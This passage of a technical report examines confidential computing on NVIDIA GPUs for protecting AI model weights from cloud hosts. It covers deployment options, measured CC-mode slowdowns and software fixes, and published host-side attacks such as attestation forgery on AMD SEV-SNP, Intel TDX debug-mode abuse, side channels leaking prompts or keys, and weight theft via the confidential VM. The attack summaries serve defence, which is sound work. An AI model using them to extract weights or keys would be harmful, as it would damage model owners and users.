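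| Key store | Azure's key services | Google's key service | Yes | Yes, with the owner's own key store |

The owner can take control of the layers in the three lower rows with enough effort and money. In the upper rows, the owner has to accept what the cloud supplies, and Azure supplies more of those layers than Google does on the A3.

### NVIDIA's three deployment forms

The second remedy Biderman and colleagues proposed was to bring one's own virtualisation software. An ordinary cloud VM doesn't allow that, because the cloud's hypervisor is already running underneath it. NVIDIA now describes three ways to deploy confidential computing, which differ mainly in who runs each part of the machine.

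Azure and Google sell confidential virtual machines. The host runs the hypervisor, and each customer gets a protected VM. Before launching a VM, the host checks settings such as memory encryption and the GPU's firmware, as NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* describes. These checks prevent mistakes, but customers can't treat them as evidence that the host is honest, because the host runs them itself.

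**Confidential containers** are for companies that run their software on Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers across many servers. Each group of containers (a "pod") runs inside its own confidential VM. NVIDIA's design, described in its architecture guide, uses open-source components such as Kata Containers, so an owner can inspect much of the software that would be closed on Azure. NVIDIA intends the design for bare-metal servers, so a developer who rents a whole x86 server could run both the hypervisor and the confidential VMs itself.

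**Confidential Bare Metal**, which NVIDIA announced for frontier developers on 21 October 2026, lets the developer take over a dedicated server. NVIDIA's product page says the developer operates and verifies the environment itself. There is no cloud VM, so the host's hypervisor, paravisor and guest agent are all absent. Of the three forms, this comes closest to meeting the Stanford researchers' condition.

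Sina reports that Google, Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing, but doesn't say that all of them offer it on bare metal. Cohere plans to build confidential computing into its Model Vault service.

### What protects the CPU on a bare-metal server

Using a bare-metal server removes the hypervisor as a possible route to the model weights, but it also removes some of the defenses against other routes. The CPU has no VM to encrypt and attest, so something else has to provide encryption and attestation.

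Intel and AMD processors can encrypt all of a server's main memory with a single key, even if the server runs no VMs. That would hide the weights from a probe on a memory module, but not from software with full privileges on the server, such as a compromised management tool. According to Sina's account of the announcement, hardware isolation, encrypted attestation and access controls protect models and data in memory and during execution, but the account names no mechanism for protecting the CPU's memory.

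The gap is widest on the systems frontier developers are most likely to want. The Grace CPU in the GB300 NVL72 supports none of the usual technologies for confidential VMs. VentureBeat calls the later Vera Rubin NVL72 the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across the CPU, GPU and NVLink, which indirectly supports the view that Grace is the weak point. The forum reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* that only the small GB10 chip lacks support is evidence against this, but it is a single line and could refer only to the GPU's CC mode.

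Grace does have one physical advantage. Its memory chips are soldered beside the processor, so an attacker has no slot for an interposer and would have to tap the circuit board.

Attestation is the harder problem. The GPU's report doesn't cover NVIDIA's driver. In a confidential VM, the CPU's quote covers it, but on a Grace server a separate security chip would presumably have to record what the machine boots. The host owns the board that carries this chip and has physical access to it, so the weights' owner can trust the driver only as far as the chip resists tampering by the host. NVIDIA would need to document that resistance before anyone could assess the design.

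### Google's A4X Max

Google announced the A4X Max, its version of the GB300 NVL72, in October 2025 (Lohmeyer, 2025). According to NVIDIA, OpenAI already runs part of ChatGPT's inference on these machines, so offering confidential computing on them would be a far bigger step than offering it on the single-GPU instances.

Google probably relies on Confidential Bare Metal to extend confidential support to the A4X Max. CloudPrice's *a4x-maxgpu-4g-metal* lists the machine as a bare-metal instance with four GB300 GPUs and a Grace CPU, so it has no hypervisor to isolate and no VM to encrypt.

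In mid-November, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, Google's list of confidential VM configurations still contained only machines with AMD SEV or Intel TDX. A list of VMs wouldn't include a bare-metal machine like the A4X Max, so this doesn't contradict the announcement. But it means Google's public documentation for confidential VMs doesn't show what an A4X Max customer would get or how that customer would check the CPU.

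### Google's own chips, and Amazon

On 9 November 2026, Google announced a second route, the TPU 8tx, which combines Google's own AI accelerator, the TPU, with AMD processors. It extends AMD's memory encryption to cover the accelerator. TechRadar reports that the processor checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory, and that Google hasn't yet published key security details. Google plans to let selected customers install the system in their own data centres.

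The protection a confidential TPU could give a model owner would depend on who hosts it. In another company's data center, it could protect weights from the host, with Google in the role that NVIDIA plays for a GPU. In Google's own cloud, Google would be both the host and the accelerator's designer. Attestation relies on the chipmaker being independent of the host, which would be true only for the AMD CPU.

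Developers who serve the same model from several clouds also have to consider Amazon. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* argues that a model is only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre where it runs. Sina's report on NVIDIA's expansion doesn't include Amazon among the cloud companies. Amazon relies mainly on Nitro, its own server hardware and hypervisor. Nitro Enclaves, its isolated environments for sensitive code, have no access to GPUs. Since 2025 Amazon has also let customers attest the software image on its ordinary instances, including those with GPUs, through a virtual TPM that is part of Nitro. Developers can use this attestation to control which image receives the weight key, but Amazon still vouches for the machine.

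## What CC mode costs in speed

A GPU in CC mode calculates at almost full speed, but data and instructions take longer to reach it. The slowdown depends on how often the software sends data or instructions to the GPU or waits for results. Published losses range from about 1% to nearly 90% of a server's output, mostly because of differences in software and workload.

### Fast calculation, slow copying

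The weights are plaintext in GPU memory, so the GPU doesn't have to decrypt them during computation in CC mode. On a B300, Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication, which is most of the work of running a model, ran at 99.8% of normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications, without any contact with the CPU in between, took 7.04 seconds with CC mode on and 7.03 seconds with it off. A test of the GPU's memory showed a larger drop, to 91.2% of normal speed, but they don't explain why.

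Copying data from the VM to the GPU slowed far more, from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s, because the CPU has to encrypt all data passing through the staging buffer. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time handles this encryption for each GPU. Their copies ran at 10.2 GB/s with one or four threads and slowed to 5.4 GB/s with sixteen.

University researchers measured lower speeds on older hardware and software. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports 5.8 GB/s on an H100, and *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) reports a peak of about 3 GB/s.

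A program can recover some of the speed by opening several CUDA contexts, which are separate sessions with the GPU. All copies within one context share a small set of encrypted channels. On an RTX PRO 6000, Yin and Wang raised the total copy speed from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24.

CC mode also slows the instructions the CPU sends to the GPU. The CPU has to submit each piece of work to the GPU, and one pass through a model can take hundreds of submissions. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds (µs) per submission with CC mode off and 15.7 µs with it on. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured a rise from 7.4 to 26 µs on a B300.

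CC mode also makes software wait where it normally wouldn't. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the CPU has to copy each token from the GPU. Serving software usually prepares the next step during the copy. In CC mode, requesting the copy can block the program until the copy finishes. Even though the copy is tiny, the GPU sits idle until the program sends it the next step.

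### A cost model with three charges

These effects suggest a simple formula for the time that CC mode adds to one step, meaning one pass through the model that gives each waiting request its next token:

*extra time = (submissions and copies × fixed charge) + (bytes copied × charge per byte) + charge for traffic between GPUs*

| Charge | Measured extra cost |
|---|---|
| One submission | About 12 µs on a B200, 19 µs on a B300 |
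| One byte between VM and GPU | About 0.07 nanoseconds on a B300 |
| One exchange between GPUs | 10 to 15 µs on a B300, plus about 11% less bandwidth |

While a model is answering, the fixed delay on each submission matters most. The per-byte delay adds only 0.3 µs to a 4-kilobyte copy, far less than the fixed delay of a single submission. The per-byte delay matters more when the server loads weights, because it adds about 71 milliseconds (ms) per gigabyte.

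A busy server handles many requests in each step, which makes the step longer but barely changes the number of submissions. An extra 2 ms adds 50% to a 4 ms step but only 5% to a 40 ms step. Faster GPUs shorten each step, so the same delay slows them proportionally more. Yin and Wang ran the same software and workload on two Blackwell cards and lost about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. Future GPUs could lose an even larger share unless the link to the CPU also improves.

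NVLink encryption accounts for only part of the slowdown in communication between GPUs. Verma and Drean found that each exchange took an extra 9 to 13 µs on H200s, whose NVLink traffic is unencrypted, and about the same on B300s. They attribute this delay to setup work in NVIDIA's firmware. Encryption has a clearer effect on bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 11% to 18% for direct copies between B200s. For all-reduce, the operation that combines results from several GPUs, they report a 10% loss, but the speeds they list, 185 and 156 GB/s, imply a 16% loss.

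### Testing the model on one step

Asad and Grunseid wrote a probe that imitates one step of a language model on a B200 without any serving software. Each step, which makes 181 submissions, took 2,644 µs with CC mode off and 6,358 µs with it on, a difference of about 3.7 ms. The submissions, at 12 µs each, account for about 2.2 ms of that, which leaves 1.5 ms unexplained.

A second version of the probe recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence of work that the CPU can start with a single instruction. The graph did the same arithmetic and produced the same result, but CC mode added only 89 µs. The unexplained delay must therefore come from submitting the work piece by piece.

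The most likely explanation is that each submission took more than 12 µs. With CC mode off, the CPU submitted work ahead of time while the GPU was busy, so most of the submission time overlapped with GPU work and the step took only 144 µs longer than the graph. With CC mode on, the GPU probably had to wait for new work. If submission time alone determined the step time, each submission took about 35 µs.

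Asad and Grunseid did measure a delay close to that, about 31 µs, when they repeated the submission test in an eight-GPU partition. They advise treating 12 µs as a minimum. At 31 µs, the submissions would take 5.6 ms of the 6.4 ms step. Verma and Drean also found that the overhead roughly doubles when a Blackwell server switches from single-GPU to multi-GPU mode, but they couldn't identify why.

But Asad and Grunseid list the probe as a single-GPU test, so this explanation holds only if the server was in its multi-GPU mode at the time. Some of the matrix multiplications may also have needed more than one submission. Running the probe and the submission test together, in the same mode, would settle the question.

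Their check against real software is also less conclusive than it looks. With vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, CC mode added 2.28 ms per step, about what 185 submissions at 12 µs each would add. They say vLLM makes about 185 submissions per step but don't describe how they counted them, so this may not be an independent test.

Yin and Wang attribute vLLM's slowdown in CC mode to copies. In their profile of a B300, 1,138 small copies to the GPU slowed from 32 to 1,389 µs each, which accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. Making fewer copies or reusing their memory barely helped, but changing when the software scheduled its transfers did help, so the copies had probably spent most of that time waiting behind other traffic.

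The fixed delay for a copy therefore varies with what else the system is doing. Asad and Grunseid put the encryption setup for a small copy at 3 to 6 µs, while Yin and Wang estimate about 330 µs for the whole setup. The formula is a good guide to which changes will help, but developers have to measure their own software to learn how much speed it will lose.

### Results on the H100

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely cited benchmark, reported speed losses below 7% for most typical requests. On an H100 handling one request at a time, an 8-billion-weight model lost 6.9% and a 14-billion-weight model lost 4.6%. A 70-billion-weight model had no measurable loss, but it produced only about 2.5 tokens per second. At 400 ms per token, an extra millisecond or two would be too small to measure reliably, so this result is weak evidence about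 a large model running at a normal speed.

In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found speed losses of 4.4% to 7.5% for a 7-billion-weight model running with vLLM on Azure's confidential H100. The loss shrank with longer prompts and larger batches, as the cost model predicts.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger slowdown on Google's A3 machine. At a fixed rate of requests, CC mode reduced total output from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for a 7-billion-weight model and from 994 to 820 for a 30-billion-weight one. The larger model's throughput levelled off at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress in CC mode, but rose to 1.01 with 40 in progress without it. They recommend starting with 15% to 25% spare capacity.

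CC mode slows a model far more when the model doesn't fit in GPU memory. Tan and colleagues ran a 66-billion-weight model that needed 132 GB on an 80 GB H100, so the server had to keep fetching weights from the CPU's memory. Throughput (tokens produced per second) fell by up to 88.2%. Their system, PipeLLM, predicts which data the GPU will need and encrypts it in advance. This cut the loss to under 19.6% across the models they tested.

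### Results on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid used the most careful design. They ran each workload with and without CC mode on the same eight-GPU B200 server, with the same disks and model files. Yin and Wang's B300 figures come mostly from single runs.

| Study | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | 8 billion weights, stock SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | 72 billion weights, patched SGLang | Under 1% as load varied |
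| Asad and Grunseid, four B200s | 229 billion weights, patched SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Same model, patched SGLang | 2.8–3.6% |
| Yin and Wang, B300 | 120 billion weights, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang, B300 | Two dense models, 27 and 31 billion weights | 13–14% |
| Yin and Wang, B300 | Two mixture-of-experts models, 35 and 26 billion weights | 25–28% |
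| NVIDIA, B300 server | 397 billion weights, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |

SGLang is another open-source serving program. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its subnetworks. Yin and Wang say the mixture-of-experts models lose more speed because they make more small transfers per step.

Asad and Grunseid's low figures, 1.5% and roughly 3%, are for answers of about 2,000 tokens. With answers of 256 tokens, the eight-GPU loss rose to 14.4%, because processing the prompt involves heavy traffic between GPUs and takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. The patched 72-billion-weight model had a median loss of 1.2% across the prompt and answer lengths they tested, and 6.5% in the worst case.

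Yin and Wang's 1.1% comes from a test that limited how many requests arrived. The server had spare capacity, so the result shows that CC mode had little effect on a lightly loaded service, but not how many more servers a busy one would need.

NVIDIA's headline figure is up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of its fourteen test settings reached 98%. The average loss across all fourteen was about 4%. NVIDIA ran the comparison without symmetric memory, an SGLang option that can speed up communication between GPUs. If that option doesn't work as well in CC mode, the loss against the fastest ordinary setup would be larger.

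CC mode slows training more than serving. On eight B200s, it made each training step 13% longer for a dense 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters. With a lower-precision number format, the dense model's slowdown was 24%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs.

Verma and Drean's results cast doubt on that as a general explanation. On eight H200s, updating all the weights of a 31-billion-weight model lost 18% of throughput, and training only a small set of added weights lost 32%. For a 70-billion-weight model on eight B300s, the losses were 21% and 30%. The losses were similar on both generations, although only the B300 encrypts NVLink. Updating fewer weights leaves less arithmetic in each step, so fixed overheads take up a larger share of the step's time.

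*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger slowdown for training. With four GPUs, steps took 8.7 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. NVIDIA hadn't released the drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers imitated the encryption with programs running on the GPUs' ordinary compute units. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for the encryption, so the 10% to 13% measured on B200s is a far better guide to the slowdown on Blackwell.

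### Why the percentages don't compare

Some studies report how much throughput falls in CC mode, while others report how much longer each token takes or how much faster the machine runs with CC mode off. These measures give different percentages for the same slowdown. If each token takes 100% longer, throughput falls by 50%. In general, if the time per token grows by a fraction *x*, throughput falls by *x*/(1 + *x*).

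| Study | As reported | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, two models | Gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, vLLM | 1.50 times slower | 33% |
| Asad and Grunseid, dense training | 13% longer | 12% |
| Verma and Drean, vLLM | 30% to over 100% longer per token | About 23% to over 50% |

Even after conversion, the results still reflect different models, prompt lengths, loads and software versions, any of which can change them more than the choice of GPU does. Small differences may also be noise. Asad and Grunseid found that single runs of the same test varied by about two percentage points. One of their early runs showed a 16% loss on a workload that really loses 2%, because a previous job had left the GPU in a bad state.

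The people who measured Blackwell have a commercial interest in the results. Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid), Phala (Yin and Wang) and Tinfoil (Verma and Drean) sell confidential computing, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs. All four companies benefit from showing that the slowdown is small or that good engineering can reduce it. They also published unflattering figures, which makes their results more believable. But the university studies tested only the H100 generation, and no independent group has reproduced the 1% to 3% result on Blackwell.

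### Software changes that recover speed

Most of the large slowdowns come from serving software written as if copies and submissions take little time. Developers can change that software without weakening the encryption.

CUDA graphs reduce the number of submissions. In Asad and Grunseid's probe, CC mode made a step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. Serving software usually can't record the whole step in a graph, so vLLM still makes many submissions. Verma and Drean found that turning graphs off in vLLM added 25 to 35 percentage points to the delay per token.

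Copying each new token in a separate worker thread lets the main program keep preparing work for the GPU. With this and related patches to SGLang, Asad and Grunseid cut the time per token on one B200 from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, which matches the speed with CC mode off. This result is better evidence for the patches than the drop from 34–39% to under 1%, because those two figures were measured on different models.

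vLLM runs faster in CC mode with one default setting turned off. The setting overlaps the copying of one step's results with preparation for the next. In CC mode the copies queue up anyway, and trying to overlap them wastes time. On a B300, Yin and Wang raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second by disabling the overlap, which recovered 57% of the loss relative to an ordinary machine's 4,522. Almost all the remaining loss comes from giving up the overlap, which would slow an ordinary machine too.

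The paper also presents a 30-line vLLM patch that uses a worker thread. In the busiest test, the patch raised throughput with CC mode on from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 with CC mode off, which closed about half the gap. The paper describes this as recovering up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the patched throughput as a share of throughput with CC mode off.

Several other changes help in particular cases:

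- **Ordinary memory for copies.** Programmers normally lock ("pin") a block of main memory so the GPU can fetch from it quickly. Verma and Drean found that CC mode cut pinned copies from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11, while copies from unpinned memory fell only from 19.2 to 15.0. NVIDIA's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, now avoids pinned memory for some copies in CC mode.
- **A different clock.** Serving software times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest. CC mode restricts the usual timers to prevent side-channel attacks, so the software can pick badly unless it uses another clock on the GPU.
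- **Less traffic between GPUs.** Asad and Grunseid's 229-billion-weight model lost half as much on four GPUs as on eight, and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. For long prompts, they recommend giving each GPU different experts and requests instead of a slice of every layer.
- **Keeping data on the GPU.** When Yin and Wang's server had to restore 1.1 GiB of a conversation's working data from the CPU's memory, the wait for the first token rose from 405 ms to 935 ms in CC mode. Disabling vLLM's overlap brought it down to 413 ms.

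For a large service, these changes determine whether CC mode is affordable. A developer that needs the output of 10,000 ordinary GPUs would need about 310 extra GPUs to cover a 3% loss, but about 5,400 to cover a 35% loss. In mid-2026 the worker-thread change was not yet standard in released serving programs, and a developer with its own serving software has to make equivalent changes itself. NVIDIA's planned trusted device path would reduce the overhead of each transfer and make some transfers unnecessary.

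### Loading the weights

Yin and Wang timed how long a B300 took to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 59 GiB (about 63 GB) of files. At the measured 11.3 GB/s, copying the files to the GPU should take about 6 seconds, but vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds.

| Loader, all with CC mode on | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Default | 287.1 |
| Default with eight threads | 56.8 |
| fastsafetensors, a faster open-source loader | 36.3 |
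| Redesigned loader with eight reusable CUDA contexts | 20.0 |
| Same, with the contexts opened beforehand and closed afterwards | 8.4 |

The encrypted link's bandwidth accounts for only about 2% of the default loader's time. An RTX PRO 6000 also took 287 seconds, which suggests the software caused the delay. The default loader handles the files one at a time and sends everything through a single context. The redesigned loader sends the weights through eight contexts at once, then assembles them on the GPU.

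The 34-fold slowdown in loading that Yin and Wang report is the ratio between their slowest and fastest loaders, both in CC mode. They didn't time either with CC mode off, so the test doesn't show how much of the 287 seconds CC mode causes. The best time also excludes opening the eight contexts, which takes 5.2 seconds, and closing them, which takes 3.9, because the redesigned loader does both outside the timed period.

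Loading time matters because a confidential VM has to load the weights again after every restart, whether for maintenance or to get new session keys. Decrypting the weight file with the owner's key is an extra step that would take about 5 seconds for this model at 13.9 GB/s, the limit Asad and Grunseid give for one CPU core, or less with several cores.

A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight puts 125 GB on each of eight B200s. At about 10 GB/s per GPU, all eight could load in 12 to 13 seconds if they load in parallel and nothing else slows them. At the default loader's speed, each GPU would need more than nine minutes.

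The difference affects how a service handles changes in demand, because if a new server takes ten minutes to load, the developer has to keep spare servers running with the weights already in place. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case in which one H100 kept switching between three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without CC mode, so CC mode reduced it by 31% to 41%. The server met a 40-second limit for 50% of requests in CC mode and 70% without it. Once a model had loaded, the GPU processed requests at the same rate in both modes, so the loss came from loading. A developer that keeps one large model on the same GPUs for weeks would avoid nearly all of this loss.

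## What a host with software control can still learn or break

A host can attack a confidential VM without opening the server. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, a hostile hypervisor can still pause, resume and copy the VM, decide which physical memory the VM uses, and control its devices. It can also read and alter the staging buffer, which carries traffic between the VM and the GPU. The hardware should still keep the weights secret.

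### What the GPU traffic gives away

Gu and colleagues tested six kinds of traffic between the VM and an H100, and nothing they found exposes weights. For five of the six, they found that NVIDIA's software encrypts or signs the contents but leaves some of the surrounding information open to the host.

| Traffic | What the host can learn | What the host might change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP, the GPU's control processor | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths | The order of commands, including repeats and omissions |
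| Small memory transfers through the GSP | Rough size, from timing | Nothing reported |
| Reports of memory faults | When a new report arrives | Nothing reported |
| Memory-management commands | The commands that set up the encrypted channels | Which commands reach the GPU, though it checks their signatures |
| Commands to erase memory | The commands themselves | The signal that erasure has finished |
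| CUDA traffic, including weights | Unknown | Unknown |

The host can learn the most from commands to the GSP. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the header readable, and the host can identify the type of a longer command from its length with high accuracy. The host can also change the markers that show which command comes next, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues describe this as a partial loss of integrity.

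The timing signal is weaker. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers through the GSP over the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones, but couldn't read their contents.

The signals that report when GPU memory has been erased are unprotected because SEC2, the security processor that sends them, can't encrypt. If the host forged one, the driver might treat a block of memory as erased before it was. The leftover data would still be inside the protected region, and the GPU erases its memory again at every reset, so this alone wouldn't give the host any weights.

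All of this information is about activity, but it could still help a host guess at a model's architecture, which the owner may also want to keep secret. Before CC mode existed, researchers reconstructed whole models from unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic. Gu and colleagues expect encryption to make such attacks harder.

The most important uncertainty is about the CUDA path, because it carries the weights. Yin and Wang's speed test suggests that the bulk data is encrypted, but this path could still have smaller leaks like those on the other five paths.

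Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences. They also noticed that newer drivers reserve two keys for erasure commands. One signs the commands. The other is an encryption key that isn't in use yet, and the researchers guess that NVIDIA will eventually use it to hide the commands. They don't link this change to their report. They tested driver versions 550 and 570, so later versions may leak less.

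### Why the confidential VM is the weaker half

A host that wants the weights has a better target in the confidential VM. The VM holds the key to the weight file, the decrypted weights during loading, and the session keys for the GPU. Any one of these is enough to get the model:

- With the weight key, the host can decrypt the file in its own storage.
- With the session keys, it can decrypt a recording of the weights passing through the staging buffer.
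- With the ability to change the VM's memory, it could make the driver copy the weights back out of the GPU.

The owner can reduce the exposure by erasing the weight key and the VM's copy of the weights after loading. The session keys have to stay in the VM because the driver needs them for every request. The GPU can't detect that someone has taken over the VM, since the commands still come from the driver it negotiated with.

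The CPU's protection also has a longer record of failures than the GPU's. Intel and AMD need a lot of code to isolate a whole operating system from a hypervisor that still manages its memory and processor time. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, count 34,862 lines added to Intel's TDX module between versions 1.0 and 1.5. The shorter list of known GPU flaws is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because NVIDIA encrypts its firmware and few outsiders have studied it.

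### Software-only breaks in 2025 and 2026

Three recent flaws show how much a host can gain without physical access.

| Flaw | Technology | Access needed | What the host gains | When the chipmaker released fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | Intel TDX | Hypervisor, and a VM that allows migration | Full access to the VM's memory | September to December 2025 |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Reading and changing the VM's memory, forged attestation | November and December 2025 |
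| BreakFAST | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Debug access to the VM, forged attestation | November and December 2025 |

Swidowski and colleagues at Google found the Intel flaw during a joint review with Intel in mid-2025. It let a host turn on a VM's debug mode while migrating the VM between servers, and debug mode gives the host access to everything inside. The host could do this even after the VM had passed attestation and received its secrets. It didn't need a second server, because one machine could act as both source and destination.

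The flaw affects only VMs whose settings allow migration. The attestation report shows that setting, so a model owner who refused such VMs was safe from this attack even before the fix. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the review's five vulnerabilities against its customers.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on the network inside AMD's processors that carries data between cores, memory and devices. The host's boot firmware configures part of this network. The researchers found that malicious firmware could disrupt the setup of the table that keeps the hypervisor out of a VM's memory, and that AMD's security processor still reported that nothing was wrong.

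AMD's bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and lists only a possible loss of integrity (an attacker could alter data). The researchers also showed that the host could read the VM's memory, so an owner of weights should treat the flaw as more serious than the score suggests. The affected processors include the EPYC 9004 series, which Gu and colleagues used with their H100s.

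BreakFAST is easier for a rogue administrator to use because it doesn't require modified boot firmware. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor change settings that the hypervisor can't change itself. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and succeeded every time. AMD (2026) rates the more serious of the two underlying vulnerabilities 8.5.

Forging attestation may be the most useful attack for a host that wants to steal the weights. The host can run its own software while producing a report that describes the owner's approved image, and the owner's key service then sends the host the weight key. The host therefore doesn't have to break into a VM that is already serving the model.

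Giersfeld and colleagues argue that the two AMD attacks belong to a larger class, because the chip's internal network trusts settings that the hypervisor can influence. XCA's *Mior* (2026), posted in September on a website about this class of attacks, supports their argument. It describes another software-only attack on the same network that also lets a hypervisor read and change a VM's memory or forge its attestation. Giersfeld and colleagues didn't test whether Intel's processors have an equivalent weakness, and Schlüter and colleagues found Intel's checks too poorly documented to analyse. The list of AMD flaws may therefore be longer partly because AMD is more open.

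### Side channels

The hypervisor is well placed to use side channels because it manages the VM's memory and disk. *SparSEEty* (2026), a paper on extracting text from AI servers, explains that the host can observe which memory pages a confidential VM uses, when the VM requests more memory, and which parts of the disk it reads.

These signals can reveal users' text. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on hiding memory access patterns, describes TDXRay, an attack that recovered prompts from an unmodified Intel TDX VM. The attack tracked the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, as it looked up each piece of the prompt in a table. The recovered prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals, even though the VM's memory stayed encrypted.

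The same method wouldn't recover weights, because their values don't affect which weights a server reads. Their size also protects them. A trillion one-byte weights contain 8 trillion bits, so a side channel that leaked 1,000 bits per second would need about 250 years to copy them.

But an AES-256 key is only 256 bits long, and the same channel could leak it in about a quarter of a second. The host already has the encrypted file, so it could then use the key to decrypt the weights. The risk is greatest when the VM receives the key and decrypts the file. Owners can reduce this risk by using the processor's built-in AES instructions, which avoid the table lookups that some attacks exploit, and by erasing the key right after loading.

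A host with software control may still be able to read data directly from inside the processor. *SKYFALL*, a recent attack on AMD chips, lets privileged host software recover data that a confidential VM has left in the processor's cache. The attack extracted the state of an SEV-SNP guest. It also exploited gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of attacks, so installing those fixes wasn't enough to stop it.

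### Flaws in the software the owner approves

Even a perfect processor would not protect weights that the owner's software leaks. NVIDIA's design guide excludes vulnerable serving code, compromised key administrators, malicious VM images, and application logging from its scope. Any of these can expose weights while attestation still passes.

A host can sign up as a customer and attack the serving software with malicious requests, which doesn't require control of the machine. The owner can limit the damage by putting the code that reads requests in a separate process without access to the weights, and by restricting how much data the VM can send out. The VM has to enforce that restriction itself because the host controls the network.

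The host also supplies information that the VM's operating system needs to start, including the standard tables that describe the machine's hardware. The launch measurement doesn't cover these tables, which can contain small programs, so a malicious host could use them to run its own code in the VM's kernel. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), a study of AMD's attestation, cites a 2025 attack that used this method. An owner's image therefore has to reject or restrict whatever the host provides, even if every measured file is genuine.

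Debugging features can leak weights by accident. When a program crashes, many systems save a copy of its memory for debugging. A model server's copy could include weights or keys, and the host could read them if the system wrote the copy to an unencrypted disk. The owner needs to turn off these copies or encrypt them before they leave the VM. Remote debugging tools and verbose error reports carry a similar risk.

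If the model owner builds the VM image, a malicious image mostly threatens the users' data. The owner is at risk if someone tampers with the image before the owner approves it, for example by changing a software library so that it copies the key.

A host might find it easier to take over the key service's administrator account than to attack the GPU or the CPU. The usual defence is to require two people to approve each change to the release policy.

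### Can patches and version checks keep up?

Defenders of confidential computing can reply that the chipmakers fixed all three flaws in the table before the details became public. Attestation also reports firmware versions, so the owner can refuse to send the key to an outdated machine. AMD strengthens this defense by designing its signing keys so that the host can't pass off old firmware as new.

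Each AMD chip contains a root secret, *s*₂₅₅. The chip applies a one-way hash function *H* repeatedly, so that *s*₂₅₄ = *H*(*s*₂₅₅), *s*₂₅₃ = *H*(*s*₂₅₄), and so on. In simplified form, firmware with version number *v* receives only *sᵥ*, which determines its signing key. Firmware can compute the secrets of older versions but can't reverse *H* to get those of newer ones. A host that uses Fabricked to forge a report on an unpatched machine should therefore have to sign it with the old version's key, and an owner who requires the fixed version would reject the report.

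Shen and Qin defeated this scheme with an attack called BadFuse on EPYC Milan (the 7003 series), the first EPYC generation to support SEV-SNP. They used software alone to extract the root secret, from which an attacker can compute the signing key for any firmware version. A host could then claim that a machine runs the latest firmware when it doesn't.

AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw disclosed earlier. That is a poor answer for SEV-SNP customers because the earlier flaw is in boot code that AMD can't change after manufacture, and the host can load the old firmware that exploits it. AMD's remedy had been for customers to check the firmware version through attestation, but BadFuse defeats that check. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan, so an owner can refuse that generation.

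Version checks also depend on the chipmaker publishing the right values. For Fabricked, AMD lists the minimum version that an attestation report should show. For BreakFAST, AMD removed the attestation values from its bulletin on 24 September 2026 without giving a reason in the revision note. Both bulletins list the same firmware releases for most processors, so the Fabricked minimum may be a reasonable substitute. But Shen and Qin explain that a host can update the SEV-SNP firmware separately from the rest, so a new SEV-SNP version number may not prove that the whole release is installed.

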